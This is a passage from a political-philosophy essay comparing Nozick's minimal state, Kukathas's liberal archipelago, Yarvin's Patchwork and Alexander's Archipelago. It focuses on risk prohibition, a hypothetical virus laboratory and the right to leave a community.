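Bader thinks the most charitable way to read the part on utopia is as extra support for a state that Nozick had already defended on grounds of rights. By itself, the argument from utopia shows that no state larger than the minimal one is compatible with every possible utopia. It doesn't rule out that people could do just as well with what Nozick calls an ultraminimal state, which holds a monopoly of force but protects only those who pay, or with no state at all.

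Nozick wrote of the role, "if any", of a central authority, and suggested that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks. Mack expected that a confederation of fairly independent protective associations would best serve such varied communities. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies that the framework and the minimal state are equivalent.

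The upper limit also describes a world in which everyone already lives in the community they prefer and nobody attacks anyone. Nozick hoped for institutions that would be best even for people who are "far less than ideal", but the limit doesn't specify what a state must do to protect such people from one another. If nobody wants to breed plague viruses, a ban on breeding them has no effect, like the ban on polygamy in a world without polygamists. If one community does want to breed them, enforcing the ban denies its members the community they think best, so the state goes beyond the limit. But a state that stays within the limit may leave all the other communities to die of plague.

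## What a minimal state may do about a dangerous neighbour

Earlier chapters of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* come closer than Nozick's argument about utopia to settling what a minimal state may do about a community that breeds plague viruses. In them, he tries to show how a minimal state could arise among people without a government. They hire private agencies to protect them, and in each territory one agency comes to dominate. A few independents hire nobody and punish wrongs themselves, perhaps deciding who is guilty by an unreliable method such as reading tea leaves. The dominant agency forbids them to punish its clients this way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the risk of a wrongful punishment is enough to justify the ban, so the agency does not have to wait until an independent has harmed someone. In return, it protects the independents against its clients, which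 makes it a minimal state.

Nozick's state therefore gets its monopoly on force from a power to forbid risky conduct. He had to explain how far that power extends, and his answer covers not only unreliable ways of judging guilt, such as reading tea leaves, but also laboratories and weapons.

### Why paying afterwards is not enough

Nozick gives several reasons to reject a law that would let people do anything to one another as long as they paid full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if nothing had happened. If the police caught a thief once in every four thefts, he would only have to repay what he took that time and would keep the proceeds of the other three. Victims would also lose the chance to bargain, so they would get the lowest price they could have accepted, even if the other person would have paid far more.

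Nozick's most original reason for prohibition is fear. If a stranger tells Ann that he may break her arm next month and will pay her $2,000 if he does, she will spend the month in dread, even if the money would fully make up for the injury. If the law allowed this, people who were never attacked would be afraid too, and no attacker would compensate them. Nozick concludes that the public may forbid acts that people fear even when they expect compensation. People do not fear temporarily losing a car in this way if they will be fully compensated.

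A rule that lets people act if they later compensate their victims amounts to a ban on acts that kill, because nobody can compensate the dead. Even when compensation is possible in principle, a person who takes a risk cannot know that he will be able to afford it.

### Why not forbid every risk?

Mining and railways endanger passers-by who never agreed to the risk, and nobody could ask every possible victim in advance. A ban on all such risks would deprive people of many useful things and leave them afraid of punishment for accidents. Some risks have to be legal, so Nozick looked for a way to decide which ones.

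A minimal state could forbid any act whose expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, exceeds a fixed limit. But in Nozick's natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the limit could be no higher than a penny. If a life is worth $5 million, the rule would forbid anything with more than one chance in 500 million of killing a given person, which might rule out railways. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way for his tradition to decide which risks are too great.

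Small risks also add up. If a thousand communities each run a project that might cause a fatal accident, the total danger can be as great as that from a thousand possible attackers, even though no single project looks alarming. Nozick thinks people may join together to forbid that much total danger. But he thinks even a dominant agency may not choose which projects continue, because it has only the rights its members transferred to it, and none of them had the right to make that choice.

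The communities could distribute a limited number of permits by lottery, but each would do better by staying out of the scheme and relying on the others' restraint. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a principle of fairness that would require people who benefit from others' restraint to restrain themselves too. Nozick rejects this principle, arguing that nobody may give people benefits they did not ask for and then demand something in return.

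### The epileptic driver

Nozick thinks people may forbid an act that only might harm others, but his *principle of compensation* requires them to make up for the disadvantages the ban causes the person who wanted to do it. For example, an epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but other people may stop him from driving because he is more likely than most drivers to cause a crash. Not being allowed to drive is a serious handicap in a society that depends on cars, and he bears it for their safety, so they should pay for his taxis or a chauffeur.

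A disadvantage, in Nozick's sense, leaves a person worse off than people normally are, not just worse off than he was. If residents stop a factory owner from using a cheap but dangerous process, he loses money but can still earn a living as others do, so they owe him no compensation. Ann also owes no compensation to a man she stops from playing Russian roulette on her.

Nozick admitted that he was not "completely comfortable" relying on a principle whose details he had not worked out. He first tried to limit it to activities that almost everyone engages in, such as driving. But playing Russian roulette on others can also be described as having fun, which almost everyone does, so the result depended on how one described the act. Comparing people's situations instead of classifying their acts makes this problem easier, though someone still has to decide what is normal.

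### Dangers that depend on a later decision

Unlike an epileptic driver, who may cause a crash without deciding to harm anyone, a community with a new weapon has to decide to use it. Nozick approaches this difference through the usual view of preventive war, under which a country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, but not merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might attack one day.

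Nozick shows that the higher probability of an attack in the first situation cannot be the whole reason for the difference. In one of his examples, a country spins a roulette wheel with a 0.025 probability of inflicting the damage of a war on its neighbour. The neighbour may use force to stop it. In another, a country is only building up its army, and experts put the chance of an eventual attack at the same 0.025. Here the neighbour may not strike first. Once the wheel is spinning, it can cause harm without any further act by the country that spun it, whereas the army does no harm until someone makes another decision. Nozick concludes that nobody may forbid an act that would be harmless without a later decision to do wrong, unless the act is already part of a plan to do wrong.

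This rule protects people from the minimal state itself. Without it, a dominant agency could forbid anyone to join a rival because the rival might one day become strong enough to attack. The same reasoning would let a state disarm every community to protect itself.

Nozick considers the objection that people who wait may be too weak to resist when the attack comes. He answers that it is "not absurd" to make them wait, even though this will leave them in a weaker position. That is reasonable if waiting only makes defence harder, but it does not cover the case where the neighbour is about to gain a decisive advantage and waiting makes defence impossible. Communities with no common government would also have no police to call when deciding whether to wait.

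Nozick applies the same rule to *preventive restraint*, his term for any restriction meant to reduce the risk that someone will violate others' rights. His examples include curfews, weekly reports to an official, gun control and the imprisonment of people who have committed no crime. The rule forbids restraint if the feared crime depends on a decision the person has not yet made. Where restraint is permissible, the public must compensate the people restrained for the disadvantages they suffer. He suggests that a detention centre might need resort hotels and sports facilities, and that its managers could be sure it was pleasant enough only when people tried to get sent there. He concludes that there is "little, if any, scope" for legitimate preventive restraint.

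### A laboratory on the hill

An invented example shows what these rules would allow. A hill town of 500 people studies deadly viruses. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a virus escapes and kills all 100,000 people in the valley below.

The town could not pay damages. At $5 million a life, the bill would be $500 billion, or $1 billion for each resident of the town, and most of the victims' heirs would be dead too. Insurance would cost at least $500 million a year, or $1 million per resident, and the insurer would need to be able to pay the full $500 billion. Nozick also considers a system in which people who impose a risk pay everyone exposed to it, whether or not harm follows. The town would then have to pay each person in the valley $5,000 a year, again a total of $500 million. People in the valley could agree to bear the risk for less, but any of them could refuse.

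Whether the state may close the laboratory in advance depends on how the virus would get out. If it would escape by accident, the laboratory is like the roulette wheel, because the harm requires no further decision by anyone in the town. The yearly risk is a twenty-fifth of the one in Nozick's example, but the expected toll is still 100 deaths a year, and the chance of disaster over a century is about 9.5 per cent. Nozick sets no limit on acceptable risk, but a limit high enough to permit this laboratory would permit almost anything.

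Now suppose the freezers never leak, but the town might one day release a virus on purpose, with the same odds and the same number of deaths. Under Nozick's rule, the state may not act until the town starts planning an attack. A powerful AI is like the sealed freezers if it would attack only on the town's orders, and like the roulette wheel if it might attack without them.

If the state closes the leaky laboratory, the valley may owe the town compensation. Say the town earned $40 million a year from its research and earns $10 million after the ban, while an ordinary town of its size earns $25 million. The town has lost $30 million a year, but its disadvantage relative to an ordinary town is $15 million, or $150 for each person in the valley. If it could still earn $25 million in other ways, it would be owed nothing. It also could not make money by opening a dangerous laboratory just to be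 paid to close it. Nozick compares this kind of deal to blackmail, because the valley would be paying to end a threat that was created only to get the payment.

A wider ban would cost the valley more. If the state also forbade the town to make ordinary medicines, which other towns make, the valley would have to compensate the town for that too. It is unclear whether the state could force everyone in the valley to contribute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Nozick's state may tax people for protection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it imposes no taxes, even for protection. If it cannot tax, people who did not subscribe could enjoy the extra safety without paying for it.

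### How much inspection?

The state also has to know that the laboratory exists and how well it seals its freezers. Nozick's most relevant remarks are about private justice. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) quotes a passage in which he allows the dominant agency to forbid any procedure whose reliability it has too little information to judge. By the same reasoning, a state could order a virus laboratory to admit inspectors or close.

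Searching every cellar in a thousand communities to find two secret laboratories is much harder to justify. The other 998 have a stronger complaint than the epileptic, since nothing suggests they are dangerous. The principle of compensation might not help them either, because if every community is searched, none is worse off than normal, and the state may owe them nothing. Nozick expected the cost of compensation to discourage preventive measures, but the state could avoid that cost by searching everybody. A monastery that admits no outsiders could fairly claim that a search harms it more than it harms a trading town, even if an AI did the searching and reported only viruses.

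Murray Rothbard, an economist and free-market anarchist, expected Nozick's rules to lead to this kind of expansion. Once the state may use force against conduct because it is risky, he wrote in 1977, "the sky is the limit". Warren largely agrees, especially because Nozick allows force against unknown risks as well as known ones. Warren would allow force only against *aggressive actions*, such as a robber breaking into a house, and not against acts that merely make a crime more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza. This line is clearer than Nozick's, but it has a large gap. Warren concedes that it does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments, a category that includes the leaky laboratory.

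Other critics denied that payment can make force acceptable. The libertarian Randy Barnett argued that only consent can, and that the idea of a "just price" set without the seller's agreement is a fallacy. Warren replies in part that Nozick's principle applies only to certain risks, so it does not let people commit whatever wrongs they can afford. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds a deeper inconsistency. In his chapter on risk, Nozick treats a right as a claim to payment for any loss, but elsewhere in the book he treats it as a power to decide, which others may not override even if they pay.

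The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that Nozick had to compromise, because people could hardly do anything if they needed consent for every act that might affect someone else's rights. But once Nozick allowed some of these acts without consent, Wolff argued, he had only intuition to decide which ones. This criticism is hard to answer because Nozick never found where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. Any other theory that allows some risks, such as those of railways, and forbids others, such as Russian roulette, has the same problem.

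### The exception for catastrophe

None of this lets a state ban a well-sealed stockpile of viruses. A ban would need an exception to people's rights, which Nozick mentions only in a footnote. He asks whether rights are absolute or whether people may violate them to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. Warren reports that natural-rights theorists still disagree about it. His example is a Professor Evil who builds a machine that will destroy reality when someone presses a button. Warren thinks self-defence covers much of what people want from the exception. Self-defence would permit killing a mad scientist to save the world, but not torturing an innocent child because blackmailers demanded it.

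If the exception exists but covers only imminent catastrophes, the state can seize the stockpile only once the town prepares to release it, which may be too late. If it also covers catastrophes possible in later years, it applies to every community able to make such a virus. With superhuman AI, that could be all of them, so the emergency would never end and the state could keep searching every community indefinitely.

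Such a state would still have a minimal state's purpose, since it would use force only to protect people from force and leave schools, wages and worship alone. But it would have powers that a minimal state lacks under Nozick's rules. Under those rules, a minimal state may close a laboratory that may leak, and arguably inspect one that it knows to be dangerous. It may not ban weapons that communities have not decided to use, or search communities that have given no cause for suspicion. A state that kept to these limits would have to rely on no community ever deciding to attack, or on stopping the attack after that decision.

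## Kukathas's liberal archipelago: toleration that rests on the freedom to leave

Searching every community for viruses would require the kind of state that the political theorist Chandran Kukathas most distrusts. Like Nozick, he wants many communities with different rules, but with nobody above them who has the power to decide how they should live. *The Liberal Archipelago* (Kukathas 2003) describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions. A nurse in Penang may answer to a mosque, a professional body, a clan association and a government, and none of them is entitled to impose its view of justice on the others.

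Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the islands in Kukathas's archipelago are communities and the sea is the wider society. The sea is liberal because people may form islands and move between them, though many of the islands are not liberal. Kukathas, in *Plato and Hobbes*, contrasts his archipelago with the Soviet labour camps that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn called the Gulag archipelago, whose inmates could not leave. He also rejects Plato's comparison of society to a ship with one captain and one destination, because borders and populations keep changing. By his count, Europe had about 700 principalities five centuries ago, 20 states in 1900 and about 55 today.

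The theory rests on the freedom to associate with others and the freedom to leave them. Norton notes that most liberals think these freedoms are necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking them sufficient. In his view, communities have no rights. In *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, Kukathas (2001) argues that communities should not receive subsidies to keep a dying language alive, and that a community should last only as long as its members remain loyal to it.

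### Why tolerate harsh communities?

Kukathas would let communities do things that most liberals would forbid. In his essay *Cultural Toleration* (1997), he accepts that they might leave children illiterate, arrange marriages, deny conventional medicine even to children, and inflict cruel punishments. He does not defend these practices, but he argues that people disagree deeply about right and wrong, that forcing them to act against their conscience is a serious harm, and that a power able to suppress every bad community would be more dangerous than the communities.

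Other liberals tolerate communities only within limits set by another value. For the philosopher Will Kymlicka, that value is autonomy, a person's ability to question and choose a way of life, so he would not tolerate a community that denied girls schooling. Kukathas replies that a person can live well without autonomy. Norton retells Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, in Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his village but has friends, a family, pride in his skill and a religion that gives his life meaning. The fisherman may even have an interest in avoiding challenges to his beliefs. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unexamined life is worthless, but the fisherman is content, so his example doesn't settle harder cases, such as that of a daughter who wants to leave the village to study in Kuala Lumpur.

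The argument about power is more convincing. Kukathas expects the people who dominate a community to be able to capture the state more easily than its weaker members can. Even if a different elite runs the state, it will usually look after its own interests first. His main example is Australia, where for decades officials took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes. Most of these officials meant well, he says, and the practice began to end only in the 1970s.

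A state can also cause conflict by officially recognising a group. Kukathas (1998), in *Liberalism and Multiculturalism*, gives the example of immigrants from the former Yugoslavia who asked Australia in 1993 to recognise them as Macedonians. Other people of Macedonian descent objected, and the dispute turned violent after the government ruled on the name. Kukathas concludes that a liberal state should be indifferent to the identity of groups and uphold only the laws that let them live together in peace. He adds that it may stop tolerating a community that threatens this legal order.

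### What outsiders may do

This leaves a state some functions, and *The Inviolable Conscience* (Mises Review, 2005) notes that Kukathas sympathises with some forms of anarchism but does not rule out every role for government. How much the state may do is less clear. Kukathas says that culture does not excuse anyone from the criminal law. If that law forbids assault everywhere, no community may flog its members, and he tolerates much less than his 1997 essay suggests. But if each community writes its own criminal law, the principle does not protect anyone from their own community.

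Kukathas seems to take a middle position on forced marriage. He thinks a British court should annul the marriage if the bride appeals to it, because her community cannot expect the wider society to enforce its customs against her. But he does not want the state to punish such families in order to change their customs.

Kukathas's lecture *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (2001) compares two imaginary societies that both forbid aggression. In the Federation of Liberty, communities may not attack one another, and outsiders may not use force to change what happens inside a community. In the Union of Liberty, a central court can send people in to protect individuals whose community has taken away their freedom without their consent.

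Suppose a sect holds a man called Cal behind a fence. In the Federation, anyone may shelter Cal if he escapes, and nobody has to send him back. Neighbours may broadcast to the sect about life elsewhere, though they cannot stop it from jamming the signal. If Cal can get a message out, he may appoint agents to free him, since they would be defending him at his request. But the neighbours may not inspect the sect's buildings to check whether anyone wants rescuing. A prisoner who cannot send a message, or has never heard that people elsewhere are free, gets no help.

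Kukathas admits that the Federation could contain slavery, and that in theory none of its communities would have to value freedom. He still prefers it to the Union, where a court would have the final say on what freedom means and powerful communities would probably capture that court. He points out that the United States Constitution, which he considers the most libertarian ever written, accommodated slavery.

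American history contains evidence both for and against Kukathas. The federal government used its power to help slave owners recover people who had fled to free states, but it later used force to abolish slavery in the South. The Federation would have allowed neither, so the example does not show which society is safer.

Kukathas says there is no third possibility. Nozick's framework looks like one, since its central authority enforces the right to leave but lets communities restrict most other freedoms. Suppose the common code let an inspector ask every adult in private once a year whether they wanted to leave. The inspector would have far less to interpret than a court that reviewed every community's laws, but would still need the power to enter each community, and someone would have to decide whether a frightened person's "no" was sincere.

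Fagan writes in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* that *The Liberal Archipelago* requires communities not to obstruct members who want to leave. Kukathas's theory therefore depends on a right that outsiders often have no power to enforce in his Federation.

### Why Kukathas thinks Nozick fails to reach utopia

In *E pluribus plurum*, Kukathas (2012) argues that Nozick was wrong to reject anarchy, because the utopia Nozick wanted is possible only without a state. Natural Rights Libertarian, which defends Nozick, summarises the argument.

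A minimal state has to collect taxes, and these might destroy communities that produce little surplus. Suppose sixty monks grow their own food and use almost no money. An annual tax of 500 per person would force them to earn 30,000 a year, perhaps by opening a guest house, even though they joined the monastery to get away from commerce. The state could exempt them, but it would then be deciding which ways of life deserve an exemption.

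The state also has to decide how easy leaving should be. It might only stop communities from locking people in, or it might also pay for people's transport and schooling. Each choice helps some kinds of community and harms others. Kukathas concludes that a state "will never be merely a framework", because it offers its own way of life and can use force to defend it.

Natural Rights Libertarian answers that these are complaints about real states, while Nozick was defending an ideal one that never exceeds its limits. This answer preserves the theory but makes it much less useful, since people who want to live in a framework need to know how an actual state would behave. The blog's better reply is that no territory has an orderly anarchy that protects rights, and that places without a state are violent.

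Even without a state, people would still have to decide how easy leaving should be. Each neighbouring community would have to choose whether to shelter a runaway and how far to defend her. Their decisions would differ, which might give her more chances of refuge, but a powerful community could threaten anyone who took her in.

### Women who cannot realistically leave

Most of the debate about Kukathas concerns people who are legally free to leave but unlikely to. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised three objections, which Kukathas set out in his 2001 reply. The first is that leaving communities alone keeps their elites, who are usually men, in power. The second is that women may accept their position only because they lack power or have learned from birth to think themselves inferior. The third is that families can coerce a daughter in private, long before she could reach a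 court.

Kukathas concedes all of this but denies that a stronger state is the remedy. He adds that a state that dismisses women's stated wishes as the product of their upbringing takes away their voice too. In his view, a practice that a community's members accept has a minimal legitimacy, so anyone should be cautious about overriding it. This is a fair warning against banning things that women say they want, but it is a less persuasive reason to leave girls uneducated, because schooling gives them more of a voice.

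In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin argued that people need *realistic* rights of exit. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and learn to put their families' wishes before their own, so the women with the most reason to leave are often the least able to.

Some members can hardly imagine leaving their community. In *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, Cannold describes a 17-year-old Muslim girl who said her parents' decision had ruined her plans and left her tormented. When her teacher suggested she might resist, she bristled and said parents come first in her religion.

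Kukathas takes this kind of bond seriously. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) opens with an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman, who wrote that she could break with the old traditions if she did not love her parents. No law could remove the obstacle of her love for them, and few people would want one to.

His reply to Okin about the ability to leave is weaker. According to *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple* (Martínez Vera, 2013), Kukathas argues that the worse a woman's situation is, the stronger her incentive to leave, and that this incentive gives her the ability to leave. But a woman whose husband beats her may also have no money, no schooling and no friends outside the community, and a stronger wish to leave does not provide them, though desperate people do sometimes manage extraordinary escapes. Kukathas does say that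 the wider society must have places where people who leave can live as they choose.

In *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, Zucker (2022) objects to treating exit and state intervention as the only two options, because this overlooks the state's own part in making women vulnerable. For example, an immigration rule could cancel a wife's visa when she leaves her husband. Repealing that rule would help her without giving the state new power over her community, so Kukathas could support the repeal too.

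### What leaving costs

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political philosopher Brian Barry classified the costs of leaving a community by whether a state can or should do anything about them. If the Catholic Church excommunicates a woman, she loses the sacraments, which is an *intrinsic* cost because no state can give them back. If her old friends stop inviting her to dinner, the cost is *associative*, and a liberal state should not interfere, because people may choose their friends. But if her employer dismisses her from a secular job under pressure from the congregation, the cost is *external*, and Barry thought communities had no right to impose it.

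The Canadian case *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) shows how hard this distinction can be to apply. The Interlake Colony in Manitoba belonged to the Hutterites, a Christian group whose members farm together and own property in common. Several men in the colony adopted the beliefs of another church, the Radio Church of God, and the colony expelled them. They sued for a share of its assets. Under the colony's articles of association, all the property belonged to the colony, and members who left or were expelled took nothing with them.

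The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the articles, so the men received no share of the farm they had worked on. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that the colony's rules made this nearly impossible for people born there.

Kukathas's theory supports the court, since nobody stopped the men from leaving the farm. He argues that the cost of leaving affects whether a person decides to go, but not whether she is free to. This is sometimes right. A worker whose pay doubles gives up more by quitting, but she is as free to quit as before. The Hutterites' position was different, because leaving meant losing the product of their own past work. Whether this cost was external, in Barry's sense, depends on whether people raised in the colony had freely agreed to common ownership.

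One compromise is to give each person who leaves a fixed payment. Suppose a colony has 100 adult members and owns 5 million in land and machinery. If everyone who left took an equal share, ten departures would cost it 500,000, and it might have to sell fields that the remaining members needed. Payments of 10,000 each, enough for a few months of rent and food, would cost 100,000. A common code could require this payment without otherwise changing how the Hutterites live. Kukathas would ask who sets the amount, since a watchman hostile to communes could set it high enough to ruin them.

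### Whom the threat of leaving protects

The freedom to leave can protect even people who never leave, because rulers who need workers, taxes or worshippers have a reason to treat them well. The protection is weaker for people who would lose more by leaving. Suppose a mechanic and a cook each do work worth 30,000 a year to their colony and could earn as much outside. The mechanic has a brother in town, so leaving would be only as bad for him as losing 5,000 a year. The cook would have to leave her children behind, which would be as bad for her as losing 25,000 a year. The colony must therefore give the mechanic a life worth at least 25,000 a year to him if it wants him to stay, but the cook will stay for one worth only 5,000 to her.

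The mechanic's threat to leave also protects the cook, but only if the colony has to apply the same rules to both. This matters especially for women, since many strict communities have separate rules for men and women.

Departures can also make a community worse for those who remain. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the first people to leave a declining organisation are often those who would have done most to improve it. If all the colony's critics move to town, its rulers lose some workers but face less opposition.

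Green's *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994) is about minorities inside minorities, such as gay members of a strict church. They are in a weaker position than the church itself because they are a minority both in the wider society and among their fellow believers. Green argued that the right to leave does not excuse a community for mistreating them, because leaving a group that shaped one's whole identity can be risky and painful. He warned that a liberal society could become a "mosaic of tyrannies" if such people were not respected.

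Kukathas quotes this phrase in his book and, as Norton reports, defends his theory by pointing to the state's record of failed interventions. He could add that someone who escapes a small tyranny may find refuge in another community, while a single large tyranny leaves nowhere to go, but this reassures only people who can leave. Norton thinks the record of failed interventions supports caution but doesn't show that the state should never intervene.

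### Children and outsiders

A six-year-old did not choose to join a community and cannot leave it. Norton would therefore require that every child get an education, and would have the state take a child away from parents who refused it basic medical care. In Kukathas's Australian example, officials also believed they were rescuing children, but they took many of them because of their descent, not because each child was in danger. A rule that let a court order a blood transfusion for a dying child would give officials much less room for abuse.

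Education is harder to regulate. Inspecting schools gives the state some control over what communities believe, but without inspections, communities may raise children who never learn that they could leave. The blogger Scott Alexander later gave the central government of his own archipelago special duties towards children. Those duties would be harder to carry out if a community could shape children's minds so thoroughly that they never wanted to leave.

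The freedom to leave also does nothing to protect outsiders, such as the people in the valley below the virus laboratory. Kukathas's 1998 essay would let the state act if the hill town threatened peaceful coexistence, but his Federation allows force only in defence of people and property, and gives outsiders no right to inspect the town's buildings on suspicion. No court in the Federation has the final say on whether a laboratory that might leak already counts as an attack, so the valley might attack a town that was doing nothing dangerous, or wait until the virus had escaped. People can escape a polluted river by moving away, but not a virus that spreads across the whole archipelago.

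## Patchwork and Archipelago: two proposals from the internet

Kukathas distrusted any authority strong enough to police every community. The American blogger Curtis Yarvin proposed a world without such an authority. Scott Alexander proposed an authority with more powers than Nozick's minimal state, largely to protect people's freedom to leave their communities. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Alexander, 2014) seems originally to have presented all three schemes as a single utopia, which Nozick had reached from libertarian principles, Yarvin from conservative ones and Alexander from liberal ones. All three want people to choose among many communities, but they disagree about who should stop those communities from attacking one another.

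### Patchwork: small countries run for profit

Yarvin wrote as Mencius Moldbug on the blog *Unqualified Reservations*, and many people credit him with founding neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy. The blog's archive carries a warning not to take everything in it literally. *Patchwork* (Moldbug, 2008) proposes replacing today's governments with tens or even hundreds of thousands of independent mini-countries called realms. Shareholders would own each realm and appoint a chief executive with total power, whom they could dismiss at any time. Residents could not vote, but they could move away. Yarvin expects realms to treat residents well for the same reason hotels treat guests well.

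Each resident signs a contract that includes the right to leave with their property. Because there is no government above the realms, nobody can make a realm keep this promise. Yarvin answers that a realm that locked its residents in would lose tourists and immigrants and be left with sullen workers. He points out that North Korea had more industry than the South before the Korean War, and that its land is now worth far less. But poverty does not always lead a government to let people leave. North Korea's rulers have kept the country closed for decades.

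To leave, a person also needs another realm willing to take them in. Yarvin admits that no realm would want people who cannot earn a living. After joking about turning them into fuel, he suggests sealing them permanently in cells with a virtual-reality world, unless a charity or another guardian takes responsibility for them. If machines did most of the work, a realm run for profit might have little use for most of its residents.

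The shareholders also need a way to remove a chief executive who refuses to go. In a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander explains why this is harder for a country than for a company. If the head of Apple kept the shareholders' dividends, the United States government would stop him, but a sovereign realm has no government above it to enforce its rules. Yarvin's solution is weapons that fire only with a cryptographic code. The shareholders control the master key through *secret sharing*, which splits a key so that, for example, any three of five holders can reconstruct it but two cannot. If the chief executive rebels, the shareholders authorise a successor, and only the weapons of soldiers loyal to the successor will fire.

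These locks protect the owners from their own soldiers and residents, but not from another realm. Yarvin relies on profit and deterrence to keep the peace between realms. He borrows Immanuel Kant's argument that people who bear the costs of a war will think hard before starting one, but replaces Kant's voting citizens with profit-seeking owners. This change weakens the argument, because Yarvin also suggests barring residents from owning shares in their own realm, so the people who would profit from a war need not live where the enemy would strike back.

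War can also be profitable. Suppose a realm worth 100 could attack a neighbour worth 100. If it wins, it will own both, less 30 in damage and expenses, leaving 170. If it loses, it will have nothing. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, attacking would leave the shareholders with 51 on average, less than the 100 they already have, so they prefer peace. If a better AI raises the chance to 90 per cent, the average rises to 153, and a chief executive who refuses to attack gives up an expected gain of 53 for the shareholders. In this example, attacking is profitable on average whenever the chance of winning is above about 59 per cent.

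A realm whose owners want glory or converts more than money may attack at worse odds than a profit-seeking realm would accept, and only its neighbours can stop it. Yarvin knew that a patchwork might merge into one state, fall under the control of its strongest member, or split into two camps that fight for the world. Xenogothic's *Patchwork QA* (2018), though sympathetic, conceded that patchwork was unlikely to bring world peace and called guaranteeing exit perhaps its hardest problem.

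### Two principles of harm

Alexander's Archipelago starts from a difficulty with liberalism. Under what he calls the *strict principle of harm*, a government may act only against violence and theft. It can do nothing about a cigarette billboard, which injures and robs nobody but leads more people to smoke. Alexander had a milder version of this problem when he was on a diet and colleagues kept leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. He was free to refuse them but knew he wouldn't.

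The *loose principle of harm* lets a government act against indirect harms like these. But people can describe almost anything as an indirect harm. One voter wants to ban gay marriage because he thinks it will spread disease, and another wants to ban religious schools because she thinks some of their pupils will grow up to attack gay people. Both disputes depend on factual questions that may never be settled, and meanwhile the stronger side can impose its view. Freedom of religion avoids this problem because Catholics and Protestants can live together without deciding which of them is right.

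Archipelago extends this solution to whole ways of life. Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to support itself. Dieters can found a community that bans open boxes of doughnuts, and believers in unrestricted capitalism can found one with no business regulations. The two groups never have to agree on a principle of harm. Each community usually has a charter that sets out its ideals and form of government, which may be an absolute monarchy.

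The communities need some common rules, so the wizard sets up a united government, UniGov. Only one of its six main powers fits entirely within a minimal state, though Alexander calls it "the perfect minarchist night watchman state" apart from its duties towards children and its role in evening out taxes.

### What UniGov may do

That power is defence. Every community contributes to an army whose only job is to defeat anyone who invades another community. Nozick's state would also defend communities against invaders.

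UniGov also controls spillovers. If some communities emit so much carbon that global warming threatens to destroy others, it orders them to stop and sends in the army if they refuse. A minimal state could do some of this, such as stopping a mill from poisoning a neighbour's well. Climate change is harder because a thousand communities may each contribute a little, and someone has to decide how much each may burn. Nozick thought that even a dominant protection agency had no right to make that kind of choice. The communities will also disagree about how much harm the carbon does, so UniGov has to settle the kind of factual dispute that Alexander hoped to avoid.

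UniGov's ban on unwanted media goes beyond what a minimal state may do. If a community wants no films that objectify women, nobody may broadcast such films to it, and nobody may import televisions into a community that has chosen to live without modern technology. A broadcast is not force, theft or fraud, and Nozick's framework leaves missionaries free to persuade. The ban also treats each community as if all its members agreed. When the elders of an island refuse all contact with the outside, UniGov helps keep outside news from a teenager who would love to hear it.

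Only part of Alexander's guarantee of exit fits within a minimal state. He imagines a conservative Christian community in which a daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a UniGov embassy and ask to leave, and the next day UniGov flies her for free to a community of lesbian separatists. Nozick's minimal state may protect her from people who try to stop her, but it may not tax others to pay for her flight. If anyone uses force or threats to keep her, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Taken literally, this would punish everyone in the city, including other teenagers hoping to leave, for what those people did.

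UniGov's powers over children go much further beyond a minimal state. It enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and every child must attend a class taught by one of its representatives. The children learn about the other communities, get what Alexander calls a basic view of the world free of brainwashing, and find out where to ask to leave. The list of communities always begins with UniGov's own capital, which admits anyone, and ends with a reminder that people who gather enough support can get a ship to found a new community. The class would help a child whose parents had told her that everyone outside was wicked. But it would also let UniGov teach every child in the world its own account of that world, which could not be neutral between a church that believes outsiders are damned and the outsiders themselves.

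Finally, UniGov taxes people who move to take advantage of other communities. Suppose an island spends 10,000 a year on each pupil and taxes every adult 4,000 a year. A couple arrives with one child, stays for the twelve years of school, and then leaves. They have paid 96,000 and received 120,000 worth of schooling, while couples who stay keep paying for other people's children. UniGov would charge the couple higher taxes in their new home and either give the money to the old island or keep it. A minimal state could enforce a contract requiring this payment, but it could not impose the tax on people who had signed no such contract.

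Alexander sees that the daughter might then owe money to the community that oppressed her, so he suggests the tax could go to UniGov instead, but she would still be paying for leaving. To exempt her, officials would have to judge whether she moved because of her beliefs or to avoid tax, and many people move for several reasons.

### How protecting exit makes the state larger

Most of these additions follow from the right to leave. Suppose the common code at first contains only that right and a ban on attacks, and that Ruth, who is sixteen, lives on a strict island. The police can guard her on the way to the harbour, but that doesn't help if she has never heard of anywhere else. So UniGov has to teach her about other islands, especially since it also helps her elders block outside media. Her parents may undo the lesson at home by telling her that the teacher lies or that leaving would kill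 her grandmother. UniGov then needs laws about how parents may raise children, and people to check that parents obey them.

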